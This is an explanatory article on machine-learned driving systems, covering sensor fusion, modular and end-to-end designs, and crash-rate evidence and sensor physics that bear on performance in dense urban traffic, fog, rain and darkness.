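# Machine learning for sensor fusion and driving control: why performance degrades in dense urban traffic and low visibility

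## How a learned driving system gets from sensor readings to steering and braking

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle for some or all of a journey. Most current systems rely on machine learning because engineers cannot write a rule for every way a pedestrian might look or every gap in traffic a driver might accept. Instead, they fit a program's many adjustable numbers to recorded examples, often of people driving. A learned driving policy is a function trained this way that maps what the car senses to a planned path or to steering, throttle and brake.

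SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, grades automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but this still counts as driver assistance, however capable the car is, because a person must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a newer class of product, often marketed as "L2++", in which the car handles the whole trip to a chosen destination while the driver stays ready to take over at any instant. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and can hand control back to a person. Levels 4 and 5 are driverless, meaning the system performs the full driving task with no handover to a human operator (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial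 Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*).

A Level 4 system drives only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it has approval to drive. The robotaxi company Waymo opened its service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 inside a fixed boundary. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it widened that boundary as it confirmed from operating data how its cars performed in local traffic. A domain can also exclude weather such as heavy snow, in which the car must stop or stay parked.

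### One moment of driving

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk. Forty metres ahead, a cyclist rides in the same direction at 18 km/h. The car gains on her by about nine metres each second, so it has roughly four and a half seconds before it reaches her.

The first stage is sensing. Each camera produces a grid of colour and brightness values, in which the cyclist is a dark patch with perhaps a red lamp in the middle. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points with exact distances, some of them on her back and wheels. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast she is moving towards or away from the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three as complementary, with lidar used for shape, cameras for street signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar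 for speed and for conditions such as heavy rain, fog or dust that block a camera's view. The system locates the car itself, down to the lane, using satellite positioning, motion sensors and often a detailed stored map.

Sensor fusion then combines these readings into one estimate of the surroundings. Many systems do this on a bird's-eye-view grid, a top-down map of the area around the car. A neural network places features from every sensor on the grid, so that the camera's dark patch and the lidar's points end up in the same spot. The perception software then works out from the combined features that a cyclist is 40 metres ahead, a metre from the kerb, moving at five metres per second.

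The prediction stage forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds, and it may keep more than one forecast for each. For example, a cyclist will probably carry straight on, but if a van is parked in front of her, she may swing out to pass it. The planning stage uses these forecasts, the route and the free space on the road to choose a path for the car, usually as a series of points, each with a time. The car might slow down and follow the cyclist, or move over and pass her with a wide margin, and either could be right.

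The last stage, control, turns the planned path into a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. By then new sensor readings have arrived, and the cycle starts again. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system at the chipmaker NVIDIA that ran at 30 camera frames a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers a little under half a metre between frames.

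### Modular and end-to-end designs

Modular and end-to-end systems differ in how much of the driving process they learn from data. In a modular system, each of these stages is a separate program, and engineers specify what one passes to the next. An end-to-end system is a single network that developers train as a whole, from sensor input to planned path.

| Part of the chain | Modular system | End-to-end system |
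|---|---|---|
| Fusion and perception | Mostly learned, from sensor data that people have labelled | Learned, and shaped by how good the final path is |
| Prediction | Learned, rule-based or a mixture | Learned, usually inside the same network |
| Planning | Traditionally hand-written rules and formulas that score possible paths | Learned |
| Control | Conventional control formulas | Often the same formulas, following the learned path; some networks output steering and pedals directly |
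| What passes between stages | Items that engineers chose, such as boxes, labels and forecast paths | Learned features, often with explicit objects alongside |

With the modular design, if the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can check each module's output, find the one at fault and replace it without touching the rest. The design's weakness is in how the modules connect. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. In the example, the planner would receive "cyclist" and a position, but not the fact that she has just looked over her shoulder. A mistake at one stage also affects the stages after it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also object that because engineers tune each module to its own target, a perception module can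 improve its detection score without making the car's path any better.

Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour the end-to-end approach, also argue that the range of possible traffic situations has no practical limit, so engineers who hand-code responses can spend years adding special cases and still not finish. An end-to-end system avoids that work, and training can adjust every part of it to improve the final path. However, engineers can no longer trace a fault to a separate module. Guan and colleagues concede that a unified network can be harder to debug, and that even when it drives well, the reason may be unclear.

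The two designs have moved towards each other. "End-to-end" once meant a network that turned camera images straight into steering commands. Guan and colleagues note that most recent systems keep internal structure, such as bird's-eye-view grids, lists of objects and maps of occupied space, but count as end-to-end because all of it is trained around the final plan. Their main example is UniAD, a 2023 research system that detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts motion, all to support planning a path. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, call this middle form "modular end-to-end". The shift from steering commands to paths as output also makes it easier to apply hand-written rules. A program can check a path against the edge of the road, the predicted position of a cyclist and the limits of comfortable braking before the car follows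 it, which is much harder to do with a steering angle alone.

The end-to-end idea goes back to 1989 and ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a Carnegie Mellon University project. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a tiny network that used a coarse camera image and a laser range image to choose among 45 directions of travel. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, and it steered a converted van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. Learning from a human driver was still only a plan in that paper. An NVIDIA group later applied the idea to ordinary cars on public roads. By March 2016 it had recorded about 72 hours of human driving, and it trained a network to convert images from a single front camera into steering commands. The system was called DAVE-2 in the 2016 paper and later became known as PilotNet. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*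 (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the car's adaptive cruise control managed speed in the first road tests, and later versions produced a path for a separate controller to follow.

### What training does

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. PilotNet had about 250,000 of them in 2016. Before training, the parameters have no useful values, so the network's steering commands are meaningless. The training program feeds the network a recorded camera frame, compares its steering command with what the human driver did at that moment, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over a very large number of frames until the network's commands are close to the driver's. Training a network to imitate recorded human actions in this way is called behaviour cloning.

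The network learns which features of an image matter without having them labelled. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA examined their trained network and found that its early layers traced the outline of an unpaved road, although it had been trained only on steering angles. An image of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. Choosing the training examples therefore replaces much of the programming. The NVIDIA team wanted a car that kept to its lane, so it discarded all footage of lane changes and turns, and it raised the share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

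The same procedure trains a perception module, using images in which people have drawn boxes around the cyclists. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's boxes match theirs. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, usually in simulation, and gains or loses points depending on what happens. Training then adjusts the parameters to favour actions that score well. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence in which developers first train the policy to copy human driving, then use reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous situations. Once the car is on the road, its parameters ordinarily stay fixed until the developer has collected new recordings, retrained the network and sent out an update.

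### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

One of the two basic ways developers test a trained policy is an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with a recording without letting the plan change what happens next. Suppose the human driver in the recording slowed down behind the cyclist, but the policy plans to squeeze past. The test measures the distance between the two paths, and the recording continues with the car safely behind the cyclist. Open-loop tests require few resources, and other researchers can repeat them exactly. But they don't show the consequences of the policy's decisions, and a sensible plan can score badly merely because the human driver chose a different one.

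In a closed-loop test the policy actually drives, on a road or in simulation, and its actions change what its sensors record next. NVIDIA built an early version for PilotNet in 2016. Its simulator took video from a human-driven car and warped each frame to show the view from wherever the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put the car back. Each intervention cost six seconds, the estimated time a person would need to take over, correct the car and restart the system:

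autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds ÷ total driving time) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds thus give 90 per cent. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the real car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

That simulator closed the loop only for the car's own position. The other vehicles came from recorded video and moved as they had when filmed. Waymo argues that a useful simulation must let other road users react when the car brakes or swerves. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that can start from a real event and continue it with computer-generated camera and lidar images. Non-reactive simulation, as Guan and colleagues call it, is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It uses real sensor recordings and scores the plan for safety and progress, but the surrounding traffic still does not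 respond.

### What developers describe using in 2026

Most public information about commercial systems comes from the companies themselves, so the descriptions below are company claims unless another source is named. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when too little detail had been published to compare them.

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, and treats its detailed maps as another input. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two branches. The first is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines data from the three kinds of sensor over time and is built for quick reactions. The second is a vision-language model, which interprets images in words and concepts. Waymo trained it with the help of Google's Gemini to handle unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Waymo says models of this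 kind are too slow to control the car in real time. Both branches feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo trains the whole model end to end, but the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts that other software can inspect.

Before a Waymo vehicle follows the resulting path, a separate onboard layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Older designs would have used purely hand-written rules for this check. In its 2026 account, Waymo calls the layer "AI-based", so part of the check on the learned policy is now learned as well.

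Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network that runs from camera images to the car's controls. In privately owned cars, the software is a driver-assistance system that the owner must supervise. Tesla also began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated recruiting text, describes 48 networks, including bird's-eye-view networks that merge video from all the cameras, which does not match the single network in later accounts.

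Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, claims that most rivals still separate perception, planning and control and depend on many sensors (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). Waymo's published design matches only the part about sensors. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an independent commentary from Understanding AI, finds that Waymo's model closely resembles what Tesla and the British company Wayve say about theirs, but adds a fast sensor fusion branch. Wayve sells an end-to-end system to carmakers, and *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with its chief executive by the investor Sequoia Capital, names Nissan as a customer.

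## Whether driving systems do worse in dense traffic and poor visibility

The claim that automated cars do worse in crowded streets and bad weather can mean three things. A system may crash more often in hard conditions than in easy ones. It may crash more often than human drivers do in the same conditions. Or it may fall short of the standard it has to meet throughout its operational design domain, regardless of how well people drive there.

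A system can be worse in one of these senses and better in another. In the invented figures below, a driverless fleet and human drivers in the same city each do a tenth of their driving on rainy nights.

| | Clear days | Rainy nights |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet: miles | 9 million | 1 million |
| Fleet: crashes | 9 | 3 |
| Fleet: crashes per million miles | 1 | 3 |
| Human drivers: miles | 90 million | 10 million |
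| Human drivers: crashes | 360 | 80 |
| Human drivers: crashes per million miles | 4 | 8 |

The fleet's crash rate triples from clear days to rainy nights, when it has three crashes per million miles and human drivers have eight. If its approval required no more than two crashes per million miles in any permitted weather, the fleet would fail despite being much safer than human drivers on those nights.

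### How researchers count crashes

Researchers need mileage as well as crash counts to calculate rates like these, but for most companies they have only the crash counts. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but not to report mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Almost everything below about driverless crash rates is therefore about Waymo.

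The crash reports are also hard to compare. Until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, and one reported a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers, however, leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported.

Researchers have dealt with unreported crashes in two main ways. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS read written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 159 (22 per cent) that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including some doubtful cases. Waymo focuses on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which are harder to miss, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

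### Driverless cars in dense cities

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. It reports about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, or 95 per cent fewer. Because three is such a small count, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 per cent from chance alone.

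Teoh and colleagues found a smaller but still large difference. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 60 to 75 per cent.

Both analyses leave out freeways and give results by city. The first two columns of figures below come from Waymo and count injury crashes up to June 2026. The last two come from IIHS and count police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024. All figures are per million miles.

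| City | Waymo's cars, injury crashes | Human drivers, injury crashes | Waymo's cars, police-reportable | Human drivers, police-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 3.60 (two crashes) | 3.48 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | – | – |

San Francisco is the most densely built of these cities, and Waymo's cars had about 20 per cent more injury crashes per mile there than in spread-out Phoenix. In the IIHS figures, the difference is about 40 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance. The IIHS comparison is based on only 25 crashes in one city and 31 in the other, and a rough calculation from those counts puts San Francisco's rate anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4 times that of Phoenix. The cars may do somewhat worse in dense traffic, but these records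 can't establish that, partly because the cities also differ in their speeds, hills and road layouts.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which drivers the researchers choose. Waymo reports a 90 per cent advantage in San Francisco, its largest in any city, while IIHS reports only 35 per cent there, against 76 per cent in Phoenix. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the estimates of human crash rates. IIHS included drivers from the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo used county records, gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and found 6.71.

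Part of that gap comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported injury crashes, which multiplies the human rate by about one and a half. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this allowance accounts for nearly all the difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, the benchmarks still differ by a factor of more than three after the allowance, probably because people crash much more often in the crowded centre than in the suburbs. Waymo's benchmark is the closer match for judging whether the cars do worse than people in the same traffic. It is still a company's analysis of its own product, although the method has been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles of data. IIHS made its judgements independently but had to use Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

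Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that this reflects how people actually drive, but point out that it doesn't show how the cars compare with a person driving well. Waymo uses a model of an alert, sober driver in some of its other research, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. The nearest substitute is a comparison with newer cars rather than better drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars.

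Crash types are more direct evidence about dense traffic than the city totals. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. It reports seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 for human drivers, and nine with cyclists, against 65. Teoh and colleagues also found a 61 per cent reduction in side-on and angled crashes (interval 41 to 74 per cent). They put the cyclist crash rate at 1.19 times the human rate, but they had only three such crashes and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so their independent analysis neither confirms nor contradicts Waymo's claim about cyclists.

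Waymo's smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, at 48 per cent. Among two-vehicle rear-end crashes, IIHS counted 13 in which another driver hit the Waymo car and two in which the Waymo car hit someone else. A car that brakes unexpectedly could cause the driver behind to hit it, so being hit from behind doesn't by itself show that the driving system wasn't at fault.

Injury figures also make driverless cars look slightly safer than they are, because many travel empty between passengers. Nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS kept. Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment, which do not depend on anyone being inside, also fell by 82 per cent.

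Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the dense city streets where they operate, but the results can't be extended to other fleets. IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in October 2023. Of these, 32 were in San Francisco. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these reports whether 41 was high or low.

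### Darkness, rain and fog

The evidence on poor visibility is much thinner. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS analysis, 26 (41 per cent) happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This may mean that robotaxis do worse at night, or only that they do more of their work then, because people who go out don't want to drive home.

Teoh and colleagues had no figures for Waymo's mileage by light or weather, and they warn against reading the percentages as risk. The 26 crashes in the dark would mean a night-time crash rate about twice the daytime rate if Waymo's cars drove a quarter of their miles in the dark, but about a third lower than the daytime rate if they drove half. Two crashes, 3 per cent of the total, happened on wet roads, compared with 5 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The breakdown has no category for fog.

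Waymo explains that it can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day because the records of human mileage are annual averages. This makes it hard to compare its cars with people driving at night. But comparing the cars at night with the same cars by day would need only the fleet's own mileage. Waymo monitors that mileage closely but publishes it by place, without breaking it down by light or weather.

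These gaps could bias the overall comparison in either direction. People crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, the human benchmark is too low and the cars are safer than they look. Bad weather can instead make the cars look better. If a company suspends service in a severe storm, its cars record no miles or crashes during it, while the crashes of people who drove through it still count in the human average. The fleet's record therefore doesn't show how the cars would have performed in the storm. Snow is missing from both the fleet and human data because Waymo's current cities get very little.

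### The 2024 finding on dusk and turning

An older study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), appears to support the claim about poor visibility. It reported that accidents involving highly automated vehicles were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human drivers at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning.

Abdel-Aty and Ding did not measure crash rates, because their records would have made the rates meaningless. In 2022, companies testing driving systems in California reported 150 accidents in about six million miles, or 25 per million. The counts for human drivers in the paper's supplement work out to about half an accident per million miles, but they include only accidents that injured or killed someone. In the supplement, the researchers call a direct comparison "not viable".

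Instead, they took 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California and matched each one with five crashes of human drivers at the same or a similar place, on the same day of the week and at a similar time. They then looked for features that were more common in one group than in the other. The result for each feature is an odds ratio. Leaving the matching aside, the invented fleet at the start of this section had three crashes on rainy nights and nine on clear days, and the human drivers had 80 and 360. That gives

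odds ratio = (3 ÷ 9) ÷ (80 ÷ 360) = 1.5

On rainy nights, the fleet's crash rate is less than half that of human drivers. An odds ratio above one means that a larger share of the fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happens in those conditions, not that the fleet is more dangerous in them. The ratio can also rise because the fleet drives more in those conditions than people do, a problem that matching reduces but doesn't remove.

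| Condition | Share of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes | Share of all human-driver crashes in the data | Odds ratio after matching (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% (14 crashes) | 4.9% | 5.25 (2.55–10.79) |
| Turning | 10.8% (59 crashes) | 10.5% | 1.99 (1.42–2.78) |
| Rain | 2.9% (16 crashes) | 5.2% | 0.34 (0.20–0.58) |

The dusk result comes from about 14 crashes. Before matching, dawn and dusk made up a smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, so the fivefold figure appears only after matching and adjustment for other features. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their result for rain goes against the idea that automated vehicles do badly in poor visibility, although the same pattern would appear if companies tested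 less in the rain. Five of the 548 crashes happened in fog, too few to draw conclusions from.

An early study by Tu and colleagues, cited in the literature review of *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025), also concluded that test vehicles adapted poorly to low light, as well as to complex traffic. The study compared the causes of accidents in road tests with the causes of human drivers' accidents. The IIHS analysis can't confirm or refute the result for dusk, because it counts dawn and dusk as daylight.

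In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify the crash reports of every company that files them, and compared the mix of crash types with a national sample of police reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of crashes among driverless cars, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. The model's classifications of crash type matched the structured records only 74 per cent of the time where Jang could check them, and he could not check this type directly. As a test, he counted every collision between vehicles in which either one turned left or made a U-turn. The share of these collisions was also lower among driverless cars in most versions of the comparison, but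 not when he reweighted the human crashes to match the places and conditions in which the driverless cars crashed.

Jang warns that the two results don't directly contradict each other. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted turns of any kind, while his figure covers one type of turning crash, by driverless vehicles only. His analysis also lacks mileage data, which is the main limit of theirs. The intersection figures from Waymo and IIHS do include mileage, and give no sign that Waymo's driverless cars are worse than people at intersections. The 2024 result is best read as describing California's automated-vehicle crashes up to the middle of 2023.

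### What approval requires

A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still fall short of what its approval requires. Waymo says its crash comparisons are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before each software release, using its own acceptance criteria and a formal safety argument. Its published crash data do not include a maximum acceptable crash rate for rain or darkness that outsiders could compare with the actual rate.

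A single crash can also raise the question. Teoh and colleagues mention a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. One minor injury barely changes a rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles, but investigators can still conclude that the car should have driven differently near a school.

### Cars with a supervising driver

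None of these rates applies to Level 2 systems, in which a person must watch the road. IIHS says these systems carry different risks, because supervising a car is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. Crash reports exist for Level 2 systems, but crash rates can't be calculated from them because data on miles driven is missing. Most of the reports concern Tesla. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Carmakers publish their own crash rates, but Goodall (2023) found that these generally use proprietary measures and can't be compared meaningfully with other data without consistent definitions of a crash and of the miles driven.

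Differences in where the vehicles were driven could alone explain why driver-assistance systems appear to do worse in rain in the crash reports. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, the share of crashes that happened in rain was about 14 percentage points higher for driver-assistance systems than for Level 4 vehicles. The driver-assistance reports came from across the United States, while many of the Level 4 reports came from California, where it rains less than in much of the country.

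Drivers also complicate the record. A driver who sees fog ahead may switch the system off, so the hardest miles count as human driving. If the driver leaves it on and corrects a mistake in time, no crash is recorded. Investigators can learn a lot from individual crashes, as in the federal investigation of Tesla's software in poor visibility, but they can't calculate a crash rate from them. To make that possible, carmakers would have to publish the miles driven with the system on, broken down by light and weather, and how often drivers had to take over.

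## What fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare do to cameras, lidar and radar

Crash records contain too little driving in fog to show how much poor visibility matters, but engineers can measure its effect on a sensor directly. The effect depends on the kind of energy the sensor collects. A camera relies on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. A lidar emits its own light, usually in the near-infrared, just beyond visible red. Automotive radar emits radio waves with a wavelength of about four millimetres.

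A camera can pick out a cyclist only if she differs in brightness or colour from her surroundings in the image. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected light, so the reflection must be strong enough for the sensor to detect. Light takes about 270 nanoseconds to travel to an object 40 metres away and back.

### How fog weakens light

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of whatever light remains, so the loss is exponential:

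fraction remaining = exp(−α × distance)

The extinction coefficient α is larger in thicker fog. The World Meteorological Organization bases its measure of visibility on V, the distance at which 5 per cent of a beam of light remains. Setting the remaining fraction, exp(−αV), to 0.05 gives α = ln(20) ÷ V, or about 3 ÷ V.

Contrast falls at the same rate. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated dataset of driving in fog, apply the standard formula to each pixel:

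brightness in fog = clear-air brightness × t + brightness of the fog × (1 − t), where t = exp(−α × distance)

At the visibility distance, t is 0.05. A dark coat and a pale wall just behind it both take on 95 per cent of the fog's brightness, and the difference in brightness between them shrinks to 5 per cent of its clear-air value.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fraction of its echo that remains is exp(−2α × distance). In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre, which gives these values:

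| Distance to object | Contrast remaining for a camera | Lidar echo, compared with clear air at the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 40 m | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

A lidar can still detect a nearby object after losing most of the echo, because nearby objects return far more light than the sensor needs. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) used a lidar that, in clear air, can detect a surface 220 metres away that reflects a tenth of the light. Echoes from a surface wider than the beam weaken with the square of the distance, so the same surface at 32 metres returns about 47 times as much light. Fog with 50-metre visibility weakens an echo from 32 metres by about the same factor, so on this rough calculation it reduces the lidar's range from 220 metres to 32.

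The calculation assumes that fog weakens near-infrared light about as much as visible light. This agrees with the formula that Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) start from in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, which gives a difference of only about 2 per cent between green light and 905 nanometres, a common lidar wavelength. But their model fitted their measurements best when they cut the textbook lidar loss to a fifth, so the true losses may be smaller than those in the table. This doesn't disprove the assumption, because the correction also absorbs any errors in how they modelled the sensor and the pedestrian. Wavelength may also matter more than the formula implies, since a review, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, reports that lidar at 1,550 nanometres is less sensitive to fog than lidar at 905, though its detectors cost more.

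### Backscatter and false returns in lidar

Fog also scatters some of the laser light straight back to the sensor. This backscatter arrives before the echo from any object farther away, and it can be stronger than that echo. Most lidars keep only the two or three strongest peaks in the light received along each ray. If fog produces those peaks, the lidar records points where there is no object and misses the object behind them.

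In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) parked cars 10 to 20 metres from a prototype lidar that records the whole signal, and used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between. For the rays aimed at a car, they measured how often the echo from the real surface was among the strongest peaks in the signal.

The surface's echo was among the two strongest peaks for about 80 per cent of rays in the lightest fog, but for only 25.5 per cent in the densest. Even a lidar that kept three peaks would have recorded the surface for only 34.9 per cent of rays there. The cars' echoes in the densest fog had on average less than 40 per cent of their clear-air strength. Attenuation alone would not explain the losses, because a lidar can easily detect a car at 20 metres with 40 per cent of the usual echo. Some of the missing echoes are still in the raw signal, and better software might recover them.

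### How far sensors reach in fog

Tests with real sensors broadly agree with the calculation, although they used different fog and targets. Ritter (2025), in *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems*, presents tests in which neither lidar nor an ordinary camera could detect pedestrians about 30 metres away. The paper mentions fog with 50 to 60 metres of visibility, but does not make clear whether the pedestrian tests were done in it. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites an experiment in which lidar recorded no points beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres.

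In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) drove a car with two roof lidars through much thicker fog on a closed track. He estimated a maximum detection range of 17 to 19 metres from how the fog's own echoes faded with distance. He describes this as the distance at which 5 per cent of contrast remains, but he uses the constant for a 2 per cent threshold. With the 5 per cent definition, his measurements give a visibility of about 14 metres.

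Lidar's range also depends on how reflective the target is. Smith and colleagues monitored fixed targets at an outdoor site through two years of British weather. Their lidar still recorded points from a highly reflective panel less than 50 metres away when natural fog cut visibility to about 49 metres. A road sign may therefore remain visible to lidar when a pedestrian in dark clothes at the same distance does not.

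According to Ritter's summary, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h, and 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h. A car that can detect pedestrians only 20 or 30 metres away does not meet even the lower requirement.

Researchers disagree about whether fog harms cameras or lidar more. Panwar and colleagues describe cameras as the most degraded, while the survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) says lidar is. Lighting may explain much of this disagreement. In daylight a camera collects enough light to register even faint contrast, and *Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios* (2019) reports that pairs of cameras measured distance more reliably than lidar in artificial fog and rain. At night the car's headlights light up the fog, which covers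 the image with a bright haze.

In Ritter's tests, two less common sensors could still pick out the pedestrians. A thermal camera records the heat that people and vehicles give off, so it needs no outside light. However, it can't show the colour of a traffic light, and objects at the same temperature as their surroundings tend to disappear from the image. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance returns, which excludes most of the backscatter from nearby fog. Ritter calls it the benchmark solution for finding objects on the road in all weather, but his talk promotes a gated camera from a project he represents.

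### What radar gains and loses

Fog scatters radar waves very little because its droplets are so small. Panwar and colleagues put them at roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across, which is at most about a hundredth of a radar wavelength. Weihmayr and colleagues tested radar and lidar indoors in fog with visibilities of 20 and 6 metres, using a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres. They found that the fog affected the radar far less than the lidar.

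Radar's long waves pass through fog but also give a coarse picture, so radar can't fully replace the other sensors in fog. A beam's angular spread is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. With a ten-centimetre antenna, the beam spreads a little over two degrees and is about two metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, so the radar may merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside her. The lidar that Ikeda and colleagues used takes a reading every tenth of a degree, or about every nine centimetres at that distance.

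Kerbs, drain covers and barriers also return many unwanted echoes, known as clutter. Radar's speed readings help it separate a moving cyclist from this clutter, but not someone standing still. A radio wave may also bounce off a wall or another vehicle on its way to or from an object. This is called multipath, and it makes the radar detect a ghost object where there is nothing. Built-up streets have many surfaces that can cause these reflections.

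### Rain and snow

Raindrops are millimetres across, close enough in size to radar's wavelength to absorb and scatter its waves. Smith and colleagues found that the echo from a radar target 175 metres away fell by about 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. At that rate, heavy rain of 20 mm per hour would halve the echo. In the most intense downpour, with over 100 mm of rain per hour and some hail, the echo fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength, and the radar almost lost the target.

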